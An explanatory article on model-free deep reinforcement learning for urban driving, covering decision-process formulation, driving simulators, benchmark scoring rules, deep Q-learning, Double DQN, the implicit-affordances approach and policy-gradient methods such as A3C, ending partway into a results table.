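# Model-free deep reinforcement learning for urban driving, and its safety limits

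## What is model-free reinforcement learning for driving?

Model-free deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to drive a car by trial and error. The network, or *policy*, maps the car's observations to an action, such as a steering angle and an amount of braking. After each action it receives a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total future reward. "Model-free" means that the algorithm learns directly from experience which actions lead to more reward, without a model that predicts each action's effects. The experience comes almost entirely from simulators, since an untrained policy crashes constantly. The method became widely known in 2015, when a network trained this way learned to play Atari games, and researchers have since applied it to driving tasks ranging from keeping a lane to crossing a simulated city.

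### Driving as a decision process

Researchers usually describe the task as a *partially observed Markov decision process*. Time advances in steps, often a tenth of a second long. At step t the world has a state sₜ, which includes the position and speed of every road user, the colour of every light, the grip of the road and where everyone intends to go. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The car receives only a partial observation oₜ, which may omit a child behind a parked van and always omits other drivers' intentions. The policy chooses an action aₜ based on oₜ, the world moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the car receives a reward rₜ.

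The documentation for *PufferDrive*, a driving simulator from New York University's Emerge Lab, gives a compact example. The observation is a list of 1,848 numbers: seven about the car itself (including its speed, its size and the position of its goal), seven for each of up to 31 other road users within 50 metres, and seven for each of up to 232 pieces of road. Each action combines one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s² with one of 13 steering positions, giving 91 possible actions. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for hitting another vehicle or leaving the road, with a small penalty for jerky driving. The observation gives exact positions but omits other drivers' goals, so the problem is still partially observed.

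Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu deliberately hid more information from the policy in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. Each simulated vehicle had its own tyre grip and slight errors in steering and acceleration, none of which the policy could observe. Policies trained without the steering and acceleration errors made no meaningful progress when moved to a different simulator.

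Training maximises the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the weights on successive rewards (1, 0.99, 0.99², …) add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 100 steps, or 10 seconds at ten decisions a second. At that rate, a crash with a penalty of 1 lowers the return by 0.74 if it is three seconds ahead, by 0.37 at ten seconds and by 0.002 at a minute. Being in the wrong lane a minute before a turn therefore barely lowers the return, even though that is when changing lanes would be easiest. The horizon in seconds also depends on the decision rate, and at two decisions a second the same γ gives 50 seconds.

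Most algorithms have to judge an action before its consequences arrive, so they learn a *value function*. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the car keeps following the current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the car first takes action a and then follows the policy. Both obey a consistency rule that the value now should equal the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over what might happen. For V, this is written V(sₜ) = E[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)], where E is the average. When a network's estimates break the rule, the algorithm uses the gap to correct them. Value estimates can also account for driving that is not simulated. Sisask and colleagues ended their simulated drives after 20 to 40 seconds but added the estimated value of the last state, so that the policy trained as if the drive continued.

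*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) sorts model-free methods by how they use such estimates. Value-based methods learn Q and pick the action with the highest value. Actor-critic methods train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values. Training makes the actor's better-than-expected actions more likely. In practice, these networks receive the observation oₜ instead of the state sₜ, sometimes with a memory of earlier observations to make up for information missing from the latest one.

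Algorithms also differ in which driving data they can learn from. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from driving that the current policy produced, and discards that data after the update. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from older driving or from another policy's, so it stores past steps in a buffer and reuses them many times. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common on-policy choice for driving, blurs this distinction because it makes several updates on each batch of data, and the batch is already slightly out of date after the first. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) counted 15 updates on out-of-date data per batch with the settings that researchers use for Atari games, and 959 with the settings that an earlier driving policy had made standard.

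### Models, and copying humans

A *model-based* algorithm learns to predict the next state. It uses these predictions to evaluate actions before taking them or to generate extra training data, so it can need much less driving to learn. But Delavari and colleagues found that more than 80% of roughly 100 papers on reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator used model-free methods, which they attributed to easier implementation and more robust results.

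A model-free algorithm learns in a driving simulator the same way it would on a real street, by taking actions and receiving an observation and a reward after each one. The term confuses newcomers because the simulator is itself a model of traffic, but the algorithm does not use it as one. Once trained, the policy computes each action in one pass through the network, without planning ahead.

*Imitation learning*, the main alternative to reinforcement learning, needs neither a reward nor a simulator. The network learns to copy recorded human or expert driving. Good drivers rarely leave the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back to it. A small error puts the network in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it makes a larger error, and so on. The standard name for this is covariate shift (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards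 learning-based planning*). A reinforcement learner makes such errors thousands of times in training and learns from the consequences. But it needs a lot of simulated driving (one of the Tartu policies went through 630 years' worth in at most ten days) and a reward that somebody has to write.

### Three ways to build the system

The older design is *modular*. One component detects cars and lights, another plans a path, and a third turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can test each component separately, and any of them may use learning. At the other extreme, *camera-to-control* systems use a single network to turn raw images into a driving command. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator of that name, compared a modular pipeline that used a rule-based planner against two camera-to-control networks, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning.

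In the *privileged* design, which lies between them, the policy receives the true positions of all road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights from the simulator. Jaeger and colleagues state that they use this design, and add that a real perception system could supply the same inputs, though less accurately.

Much work called "end-to-end" uses privileged input, which is information from the simulator that a camera cannot provide. Delavari and colleagues describe model-free methods as standard for end-to-end driving, yet the inputs they catalogue include semantic maps and the simulator's record of vehicle motion. A network that computes a steering angle from perfect positions skips perception. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules for the simulator's public competition, forbid privileged input under penalty of a ban. A privileged policy's score on CARLA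 routes is therefore not a valid leaderboard entry, and comparing it with camera-driven entries makes the policy look better than it is.

### What makes city streets hard

Driving on a motorway mostly means staying in lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles, but in a city road users also cross each other's paths. The map of Tartu that Sisask and colleagues used has junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes, small streets where traffic from the right has priority, and pedestrians who step into the road away from crossings. Local habits also matter. Karnchanachari and colleagues recorded double parking in Boston, customary turn-taking for left turns in Pittsburgh, and crowds at casino entrances in Las Vegas. Stopping at red lights is difficult to learn because the policy has to give up progress to avoid a penalty, and it learns mostly from making progress.

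Other drivers also react to the car, so whether a gap in traffic is safe depends on what they do once the car moves into it. The Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. The car and the approaching vehicle both braked in time, but neither then cleared the road, so both stayed stopped.

The most serious failures are also the rarest, and percentages make them easy to overlook. Emerge Lab gives a recipe for training a policy that reaches more than 95% of its goals and crashes or leaves the road in 3% of episodes. Each episode lasts 300 steps, or 30 seconds, so this rate means an incident about every 17 minutes of driving, on roads with no working traffic lights. As the policy improves, incidents become rarer, so it has less experience from which to learn to avoid them.

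### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop* test replays a recorded drive and measures how far the policy's output at each moment is from what the human did, without letting that output move the car. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy controls the car, so errors build up and other road users may respond. *nuPlan-R* (2025) argues that open-loop tests cannot establish whether a plan is safe over a longer stretch because they leave out the interaction between the car and its surroundings.

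Closed-loop tests still differ in what the other traffic does. *NuPlan* (2021), the first paper on the benchmark of that name, separates a non-reactive version, in which other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, from a reactive one. Replay produces false collisions. If the policy brakes where the human did not, the car behind drives into it, because its recording has no brake lights to respond to. The usual remedy is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for one vehicle following another:

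dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the follower's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap ahead, s* the desired gap, and a the maximum acceleration, while δ sets how gently the vehicle approaches v₀. The vehicle speeds up on an open road and slows as the gap shrinks. IDM cars drive predictably and courteously, so they are an easier test than real traffic. In nuPlan's reactive version, only vehicles follow the formula, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording.

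### The simulators

**CARLA** uses a game engine to render fictional towns, with weather, vehicle physics, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner). It is the natural choice for training from images, but it is slow. Resetting a scene in its leaderboard software can take 60 seconds. Jaeger and colleagues rewrote that software for speed and gave their policy a schematic view from above instead of camera images, but 10 million training steps still took 32 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or about 87 steps a second.

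nuPlan is built on 1,282 hours of recorded human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, sorted into 73 types of scenario. The recordings exclude night and heavy rain. The simulation moves objects on a map and does not render new images when the car departs from the recording. nuPlan suits testing better than training because it runs slowly. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) reports that the PufferDrive simulator runs roughly 9,000 times as many steps per second.

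**Waymax**, from Waymo and Google DeepMind, also replays or alters real traffic, using more than 100,000 nine-second snippets, and it simulates no sensors. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) reports that one step of a scene takes 0.75 milliseconds on a V100 graphics processor and 131 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Running sixteen scenes in parallel takes 2.48 milliseconds a step, or about 6,500 scene steps a second, not counting the time spent on learning.

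**PufferDrive** is a driving simulator that represents the world as boxes and line segments. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 300,000 steps a second on a single graphics processor, with learning included. Each step covers a tenth of a second, so this is more than eight hours of simulated driving every second. That release listed traffic lights as future work, but the version that Sisask and colleagues modified includes them.

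These speeds are only roughly comparable. PufferDrive's figure counts a step for each car the policy controls, and a scene may hold dozens, while Waymax's counts steps of whole scenes. Speed also depends on hardware. *GPUDrive* (2024), the paper on PufferDrive's predecessor, reports 200,000 to 500,000 agent steps a second in training, while Cornelisse and colleagues measured 50,000 for the same simulator on a consumer graphics card. Still, PufferDrive is thousands of times faster than CARLA, which explains why the largest training runs don't use simulated cameras.

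### How the benchmarks keep score

CARLA's leaderboard gives each route two numbers. *Route completion* is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The *infraction penalty* starts at 1 and shrinks with each offence. Their product is the *driving score* (DS), with a maximum of 100. The penalty has changed between versions, as a comparison of the current rules with CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* makes clear:

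| Infraction | Version 2.0: multiply by | Version 2.1: add to the divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Suppose a policy covers 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 use the same coefficients for these offences, so both give a score of 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6. Version 2.1 divides by 1 + 0.70 + 0.40 = 2.10 instead, which gives 80 / 2.10 ≈ 38.1. A DS means little without its version number because the same driving can receive different scores.

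CARLA changed its scoring rule in March 2025 because teams had found that stopping early could raise their scores. Under the old rule, a policy that hits a vehicle after every 20% of the route scores 14.4 if it stops at 40% and 7.8 if it finishes. Under the new rule, it scores 16.7 if it stops at 40% and 22.2 if it finishes. Both rules still combine harm and route completion into one score, so a policy that completes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as one that drives half the route faultlessly and stops.

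The overall DS is the average of the route scores, not the product of average completion and average penalty. On the version 1.0 test routes, one Tartu policy averaged 84% completion and a penalty of 0.41. The product of these is 34, but the policy's DS was 29.

Three test sets come up often in the literature. *Longest6* is a set of long CARLA routes under version 1.0. *Longest6 v2* is Jaeger and colleagues' conversion of it to version 2.0. It has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. Its background traffic drives two to three times faster than in *Longest6*, so scores on the two sets are not comparable. *Val14* consists of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios.

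The nuPlan score is a weighted average of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, multiplied by factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. Those factors can be zero, so a single at-fault crash can reduce a policy's score for the whole scenario to zero, whereas CARLA 2.0 would take off 40 or 50%.

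## How does deep Q-learning drive a car?

Several times a second, a deep Q-network receives the latest camera images. For each action on a fixed list, such as "steer slightly left at half throttle", it estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking that action. The car then executes the action with the highest estimate. No separate component chooses the action, so the driving can only be as good as the estimates.

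### From the Bellman equation to an update

V and Q, as defined so far, describe the return from following the current policy. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, instead estimates the return from driving as well as possible. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. A driver who knew these values for the next state s′ would simply take the best action there, so Q* has to satisfy

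Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for Q*, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. Q-learning uses it as a recipe for corrections. After each step the algorithm computes a target, y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), from its own current estimates. Then it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[y − Q(s, a)]

The step size α is a small number such as 0.1. If the drive ended on that step, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward.

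Suppose the car brakes too late and hits a van. The crash first lowers the value of the last action before impact. Once every action in that last state has a low value, the target for the previous step also falls, and so on back to the moment when braking would still have helped. Each correction needs only one recorded step (a state, an action, a reward and a next state). Q-learning is off-policy because it can use that step regardless of why the car took the action.

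### The Atari network

A table with one entry per state and action is enough for a small problem. It doesn't work with camera images, because the car almost never receives the same image twice. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network and trained it to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score.

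The network's input was the four most recent screens, each as an 84 × 84 greyscale image, because a single image shows where a ball is but not where it is heading. Three convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns, fed a layer of 512 units, which fed one output for each valid action. Each game had between 4 and 18 valid actions. The network could rate them all in a single pass, whereas some earlier networks took the action as an input and needed a separate pass for each one.

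Neural networks were considered unreliable in this role. Correcting one estimate changes the network's weights, which also shifts the estimates for other states, including the next state. Because the target depends on the next state's estimates, raising a value can raise its own target, and training may oscillate or diverge. Mnih and colleagues countered this in two ways.

The buffer of past steps, called a *replay memory*, held the most recent million frames of play, and each update used 32 steps drawn from it at random. Random draws mix old situations with new ones, which helps because consecutive steps look much alike. A car on a long straight road would produce thousands of similar examples, and a network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever the car was doing at the time. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely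 without the replay memory.

The algorithm calculated its targets using a *target network*, a copy of the main, or online, network. The target is y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), where θ⁻ stands for the copy's weights. These weights stayed fixed for a set number of updates between refreshes, so an increase in the online network's estimates could not immediately raise the targets.

The algorithm also had to try actions that did not yet have high estimated values, so it used *epsilon-greedy* exploration. With probability ε it picked a random action, and otherwise it picked the one with the highest estimated value. Training began with ε = 1, when every action was random, and ε fell to 0.1 over the first million frames. At ε = 0.1, a car that makes ten decisions a second would issue one random command per second on average.

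Because scores differ widely between games, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. They acknowledged that the network then could not tell large rewards from small ones. This would be a problem in driving, because a policy trained this way would receive the same penalty for clipping a kerb as for hitting a pedestrian.

The team trained the same design from scratch on each game, using 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind it. It did worst, relative to the tester, on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires planning over long periods.

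"Human-level" meant the level of that tester, who had practised each game for about two hours. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) instead compared Rainbow, a stronger successor, with world records. With no time limit on play, Rainbow's median score was 2.8% of the way from random play to the record, and Rainbow beat the record in three of 58 games.

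### Why the values come out too high

The maximum in the target favours lucky errors. Suppose that the car receives a reward of 1, the discount is 0.99, and two actions are possible in the next state. The target network values steering left at 10 and holding straight at 12. DQN takes the larger value:

y = 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88

Now suppose both actions are really worth 11. The correct target is then 1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.89. The two estimates are right on average, but DQN uses the higher one, so its target is 0.99 too high. If the errors were swapped, DQN would pick the other action and its target would be too high by the same amount.

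van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, separated choosing the action from valuing it. In their *Double DQN*, the online network picks the action and the target network supplies its value:

y = r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

Here argmax means the action with the highest value. If the online network rates steering left highest, the target uses the target network's value for steering left, which is 10:

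y = 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9

This particular target is too low, but Double DQN helps over many updates because when one network overrates an action by chance, the other may not. With the same two networks, the Double DQN target is never higher than the DQN target, since DQN always uses the largest value on the list.

A longer list of actions usually makes the bias worse. If all m actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the target is too high by γ(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.33 for two actions, 0.59 for four and 0.94 for 36. In practice the bias differs between states, and each inflated value enters the targets of the states that lead to it. This can change the ranking of the actions, whereas an equal bias everywhere would preserve it and do no harm.

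Van Hasselt and colleagues measured overestimation by comparing the values that trained networks predicted on six Atari games with the returns they then obtained. DQN's predictions were consistently too high, vastly so in some games, and its scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to the actual returns, and its training was steadier.

Double DQN reduces overestimation but does not remove it, because its second network is only an older copy of the first and shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two Q-functions instead in *Deep Double Q-learning*. Their method outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and reduced overestimation further.

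### Steering from a list

Q-learning has to find the largest Q-value both to choose an action and to compute a training target. With 36 actions, a computer compares 36 outputs. But a steering wheel can take any angle, so finding the best one would require a search over the network's outputs at every driving step and for every training example. The usual solution is to limit the car to a few fixed angles.

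A short list of actions makes the car weave. If a bend needs three degrees of steering and the list has zero and five but nothing in between, the car has to alternate between them. A longer list allows finer control, but each steering position has to be paired with each throttle and brake setting. With four of those settings, nine steering positions make 36 actions and 27 make 108. The network has to learn a value for each action, even though neighbouring steering angles have nearly the same effect.

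Wolf, Hubschneider and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to drive in a real world simulation with deep Q-Networks*, were among the first to steer a car with deep Q-learning, though in a simulator. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, write that the system could choose only coarse steering angles. They count it among the approaches that dealt with simple scenarios, without complex roads or much interaction with other traffic.

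*End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016) compared a DQN with an algorithm that steers continuously. Both learned to stay in lane on a track in TORCS, a racing simulator. On the bends, the DQN's fixed list of actions made it turn the wheel in separate jerks, while the other car followed a smooth curve. The DQN also learned faster and drove better without its replay memory, the opposite of the Atari result, although lane keeping on one track is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

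Q-learning can also handle continuous steering if the Q-function has a shape that makes the best action easy to compute. *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) makes Q a quadratic function of the action, so a formula gives the best action directly. However, a quadratic has only one peak, so it cannot represent the two peaks in the true Q when a car could pass an obstacle on either side but not drive through the middle.

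### City driving with a frozen encoder

The Atari design could not be used unchanged on city streets, because a traffic light on the far side of a junction disappears in an 84 × 84 image. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found that 288 × 288 colour images were the smallest in which a network could still recognise the lights well. Four of these images hold 35 times as much data as the Atari input, so a replay memory of a million steps would have grown from 6 GB to about 210 GB. They also require a larger network, and a single reward per step gives that network little to learn from.

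The team therefore split the training into two phases. In the first, they trained an image encoder by supervised learning on about a million frames recorded while CARLA's autopilot drove, using correct answers supplied by the simulator. The encoder was a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with about 140 times as many convolutional weights as DQN. It learned to assign each part of the image to one of six classes (moving obstacles, traffic lights, road markings, road, pavement and background) and to identify the state of the traffic light. It also learned to estimate the distance to the light and the car's position and angle in the lane, and to detect whether the car was in a junction.

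In the second phase, they froze the encoder and used reinforcement learning to train only the layers behind it. Those layers received the encoder's internal features, a block of 512 × 4 × 4 numbers, rather than its explicit predictions, such as "red light". This is why the approach is called *implicit affordances*; an affordance is a fact that bears directly on how to drive. The replay memory could now store features instead of images, using about a twentieth of the space.

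The autopilot always keeps to the middle of the lane, so the encoder suffered from covariate shift and did badly as soon as the learning car strayed from the middle. The team solved this by moving the camera around the autopilot's position during recording, a step they call mandatory for good results.

The trained policy used one front camera, the car's recent speeds and steering angles, and a navigation command such as "turn left". It had no privileged input while driving, although the encoder's labels and the reward came from the simulator.

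For the second phase, the team used Rainbow-IQN Ape-X, an algorithm they had built for Atari. Rainbow adds six improvements to DQN, including the Double DQN target and *prioritised replay*, which trains more often on steps whose value the network predicted badly. Another improvement predicts the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average, and IQN is a newer way to do this. Ape-X collects experience from several simulators at once, which the team needed because a single copy of CARLA was too slow. They dropped Rainbow's "dueling" network, one of the six improvements, because it added parameters without improving performance.

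In early trials, five steering positions were too few, and the car swung from side to side and left its lane. The team switched to 9 or 27 positions, which combined with three throttle settings and one brake setting to give 36 or 108 actions. They also averaged the outputs of three snapshots of the network, saved for example after 8, 9 and 10 million steps. If one snapshot steers a quarter of the way left and two steer straight, the car steers a twelfth of the way left, which may not be one of the available positions. Because the snapshots share the frozen encoder, averaging added less than 10% to the computing time. It consistently reduced the weaving, and all the published results use it.

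The reward had three parts. The car earned up to 1 per step for driving at a *desired speed*, which was normally 40 km/h but fell towards zero as the car approached a red light or an obstacle. It lost up to 1 for distance from the middle of the lane and also lost reward for pointing away from the direction of the road. Leaving the lane, hitting anything, running a red light or stopping for no reason ended the episode with a reward of −1.

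Each standard training run lasted 20 million steps, divided among three simulators. At ten steps a second, that is 23 days of driving, about a ten-thousandth of the 630 years used to train one of the Tartu policies.

### What each ingredient contributed

The team tested the policies in Town05, the same CARLA town used for training, which has multi-lane roads and American-style traffic lights on the far side of the junction. Each of the ten routes crossed ten junctions, with 50 other vehicles, changing weather, and a pedestrian stepping out ahead of the car every 20 to 30 seconds. The main score was the percentage of junctions crossed. Only leaving the road ended a test, so a car could run a red light or hit someone and still get credit for later junctions.

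The method failed without the first phase. Networks trained from scratch on the reward alone crossed fewer than 10% of junctions, and the team stopped those runs after 10 million steps. A frozen encoder with random weights scored zero. The policy crossed 64% of junctions when the encoder was trained with the full set of labels, 42% when it had not learned to segment the image, and 27% when it had not learned the state of the traffic lights.

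Leaving out a label led to errors in the behaviour that depended on it. Without segmentation, the car passed 63% of pedestrians safely, compared with 76% with the full encoder. Without light states, it obeyed 80% of traffic lights, compared with 98%. Even 80% is far above chance, since the lights were green only a quarter of the time. Toromanoff and colleagues guess that some information about colour reached the policy through the segmentation's traffic-light class.

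The averages for the full encoder and the one without segmentation come from two runs each. After 10 million steps, with five or six runs each, the two encoders performed about the same (25% and 28%), so the benefit of segmentation appeared only in the second half of training.

For the remaining tests the team used a better-trained encoder and changed the reward or the steering:

| Version | Junctions crossed | Lights obeyed | Pedestrians passed safely | Average angle to the road |
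|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 steering positions | 75.8% | 98.3% | 81.6% | 0.84° |
| 9 steering positions | 74.4% | 98.5% | 84.6% | 0.88° |
| 27 positions, each a change to the previous angle | 64.5% | 98.7% | 85.1% | 1.64° |
| No reward for pointing along the road | 64.7% | 99% | 77.7% | 1.39° |
| Constant desired speed | 50.3% | 31% | 42% | 1.51° |

Nine positions worked as well as 27, at least with averaged snapshots. Letting the network choose a change in the steering angle made the weaving worse, though it might have been expected to smooth the driving. The team repeated only some of the encoder tests, so differences of a few points here mean little.

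In the last row, the desired speed stayed at 40 km/h everywhere, so the car had to learn to brake only from the episodes that ended in a crash or at a red light. It barely learned to brake. It obeyed 31% of lights, when a car that ignored them would have scored about 25%, and it hit more than half of the pedestrians.

Yet braking was the better choice under that reward. If the discount is 0.99 and the car waits ten seconds at a light, it earns nothing for speed while it waits, but the driving afterwards is worth up to 0.37 × 100 = 37, compared with −1 for running the light. The car probably didn't learn to brake because it kept crashing and rarely collected those later rewards, so it estimated little benefit from waiting. The successful versions received a signal at every step for how fast to go, so their braking depended heavily on a rule that people had written into the reward.

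Even the versions with the best scores often hit pedestrians. The version with 27 positions hit 18% of the people who stepped out in front of it. Since one stepped out every 20 to 30 seconds, it hit someone about every two to three minutes. The test was deliberately harsh, and some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, but no version in the table came near a tolerable rate.

### New towns, new weather and a competition

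The next test used two unfamiliar towns, one with American traffic lights and one with European lights, which stand in a different position. The policy trained only in Town05 crossed 42.6% of junctions in the American town and 2.4% in the European one. Toromanoff and colleagues then trained a policy in three towns at once, one European and two American. It crossed 58.4% of junctions in the unfamiliar European town but only 36.2% in the American one.

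Variety in training clearly helped where the first policy had failed, but it is uncertain how much of the gain came from variety, because the second policy also trained for 50 million steps instead of 20 million. The encoder's training images came mainly from one American and one European town, so the score of 2.4% suggests that training the encoder on European streets is not enough when the decision-making layers have not been trained on them. Both American scores are well below the 76% that the best single-town policy reached in Town05.

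The team also ran the method on existing CARLA benchmarks and compared it mainly with *Learning by Cheating*, an imitation learning method from the same year. On the original benchmark's hardest task, in the training town and familiar weather, both methods completed every route, while the reinforcement learner from the first CARLA paper completed 7%. On NoCrash, a harder benchmark, the Q-learner completed 70% of routes in dense traffic and familiar weather, and *Learning by Cheating* completed 71%.

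The team trained a version in one town, using only the benchmark's training weathers. In unfamiliar weather on empty streets in the same town, it completed 36% of the NoCrash routes, against 87% for *Learning by Cheating*. Most of its failures were timeouts in which the encoder misclassified sunlight reflected from the road as moving obstacles, so the car braked and never set off again. More driving could not have corrected this error, because the encoder's weights were frozen.

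The project's best-known result came from the 2019 CARLA Challenge, which tested entrants on unseen maps with both kinds of traffic light. Toromanoff and colleagues report that they won the camera-only track using a single front camera. They also say their policy was the first trained by reinforcement learning to drive successfully from camera images in a city with traffic lights. The win shows that the method could compete with other camera-based systems of the time, which is a lower standard than driving safely.

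### Why most researchers moved on

Steering was the most direct reason to move beyond DQN. Chen and colleagues complained in 2019 that most driving researchers were still using basic algorithms such as DQN. On a busy roundabout in the CARLA simulator, they compared Double DQN with TD3 and SAC, two newer algorithms that output continuous commands. TD3 and SAC still learn Q-values, but a second network outputs the action, so nobody has to list the possible actions in advance.

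A finite list of actions can work, as PufferDrive's 91 actions show. But faster simulators have removed some of Q-learning's main advantage, which is that it can reuse old data. Toromanoff and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it needs less driving than methods that learn a policy directly, which mattered because CARLA was slow. A simulator as fast as PufferDrive can generate new data quickly, while a replay memory still takes up space. Delavari and colleagues call PPO the dominant model-free algorithm in autonomous driving research and credit its stability and simplicity. Jaeger and colleagues used PPO for *CaRL* in 2025.

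A September 2025 survey by Delavari and colleagues lists DQN, alongside PPO and SAC, as a method that CARLA studies still rely on, and describes about 20 papers that use DQN or a close variant. Many of these papers tackle a single task, such as a roundabout, an intersection or following another car. One other group, Chekroun and colleagues, used Rainbow-IQN Ape-X.

Some of this work uses the fact that a Q-network assigns a value to every action. One study in the survey runs the network several times with random parts switched off, measures how much each action's value varies, and chooses the highest-valued action whose variation stays below a set limit. Deshpande and colleagues train one Double DQN for safety and another for speed, and give safety priority unless its value drops below a threshold. Both methods depend on accurate Q-values, so the overestimation that van Hasselt and colleagues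 measured on Atari would directly weaken them.

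## How do policies learn continuous steering and braking?

A network can output a steering angle directly if training adjusts the policy instead of ranking a list of actions. Policy-gradient methods try slightly different commands and make the ones that turned out well more likely. Other methods learn Q-values, as DQN does, and adjust the steering in the direction that increases Q. Most continuous driving policies are trained in one of these two ways.

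### The policy gradient

In the first approach, the policy is random during training. For each command the network outputs a mean and a spread, which together define a bell curve, and the car executes a random draw from that curve. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)]

Here J(θ) is the policy's expected return, Gₜ is the return that followed the action, and π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability (or density, for a bell curve) of choosing that action. The symbol ∇ denotes the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. This rule belongs to the REINFORCE family, which Williams published in 1992. It doesn't require listing the possible actions or searching for the best one.

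Suppose the policy's mean steering angle is 2° to the left with a standard deviation of 1°, and it randomly draws 3°. For a bell curve, the slope of log π with respect to the mean is (3 − 2)/1² = 1. Multiplying this slope by +2 and by a step size of 0.05 moves the mean to 2.1°. Multiplying by −2 instead of +2 moves it to 1.9°.

Multiplying by raw returns makes REINFORCE's updates noisy. On a quiet road the return might be about 60 however the car steers, so REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every action it samples. These pushes cancel out over a very large number of samples, but only partly in a batch of ordinary size. Subtracting a *baseline*, the return the car could expect from that state anyway, removes much of the noise without changing the average direction of the updates. With a baseline of 60, a return of 62 counts as +2 and a return of 57 as −3.

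With V(s) as the baseline, the multiplier becomes an estimate of the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour. The network that learns V is the critic, and the policy is the actor. The simplest estimate uses a single step:

Aₜ ≈ rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the car brakes for a pedestrian, receives a reward of 0.2 on that step, and moves from a state worth 60 to one worth 63, the advantage is 0.2 + 0.99 × 63 − 60 = 2.57. The actor can learn that braking was a good choice without waiting for the rest of the drive. An estimate can also add up several real rewards before using V, which makes it less dependent on the critic's errors but noisier.

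In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) turned this scheme into A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). A3C runs several copies of the simulator at once, and each copy contributes updates to one shared set of weights. Because the copies are in different situations at any moment, their updates are less alike, so A3C doesn't need DQN's replay memory. The objective also includes a small bonus for *entropy* (how spread out the policy's choices are) to discourage the policy from settling on one action too early.

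### A3C in the first CARLA paper

*CARLA* compared A3C, a reinforcement learner, with an imitation learner. A3C received the two latest camera images, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, along with its speed, its distance to the goal, the damage from collisions and a command such as "turn left". It trained on 10 million steps from ten copies of the simulator, equivalent to about 12 days of driving.

Each test drive had to reach a goal within the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h. The car could ignore traffic lights and speed limits, and a collision did not end the drive. The success rates were:

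| Task | Training town: A3C / imitation | New town: A3C / imitation | New weather: A3C / imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
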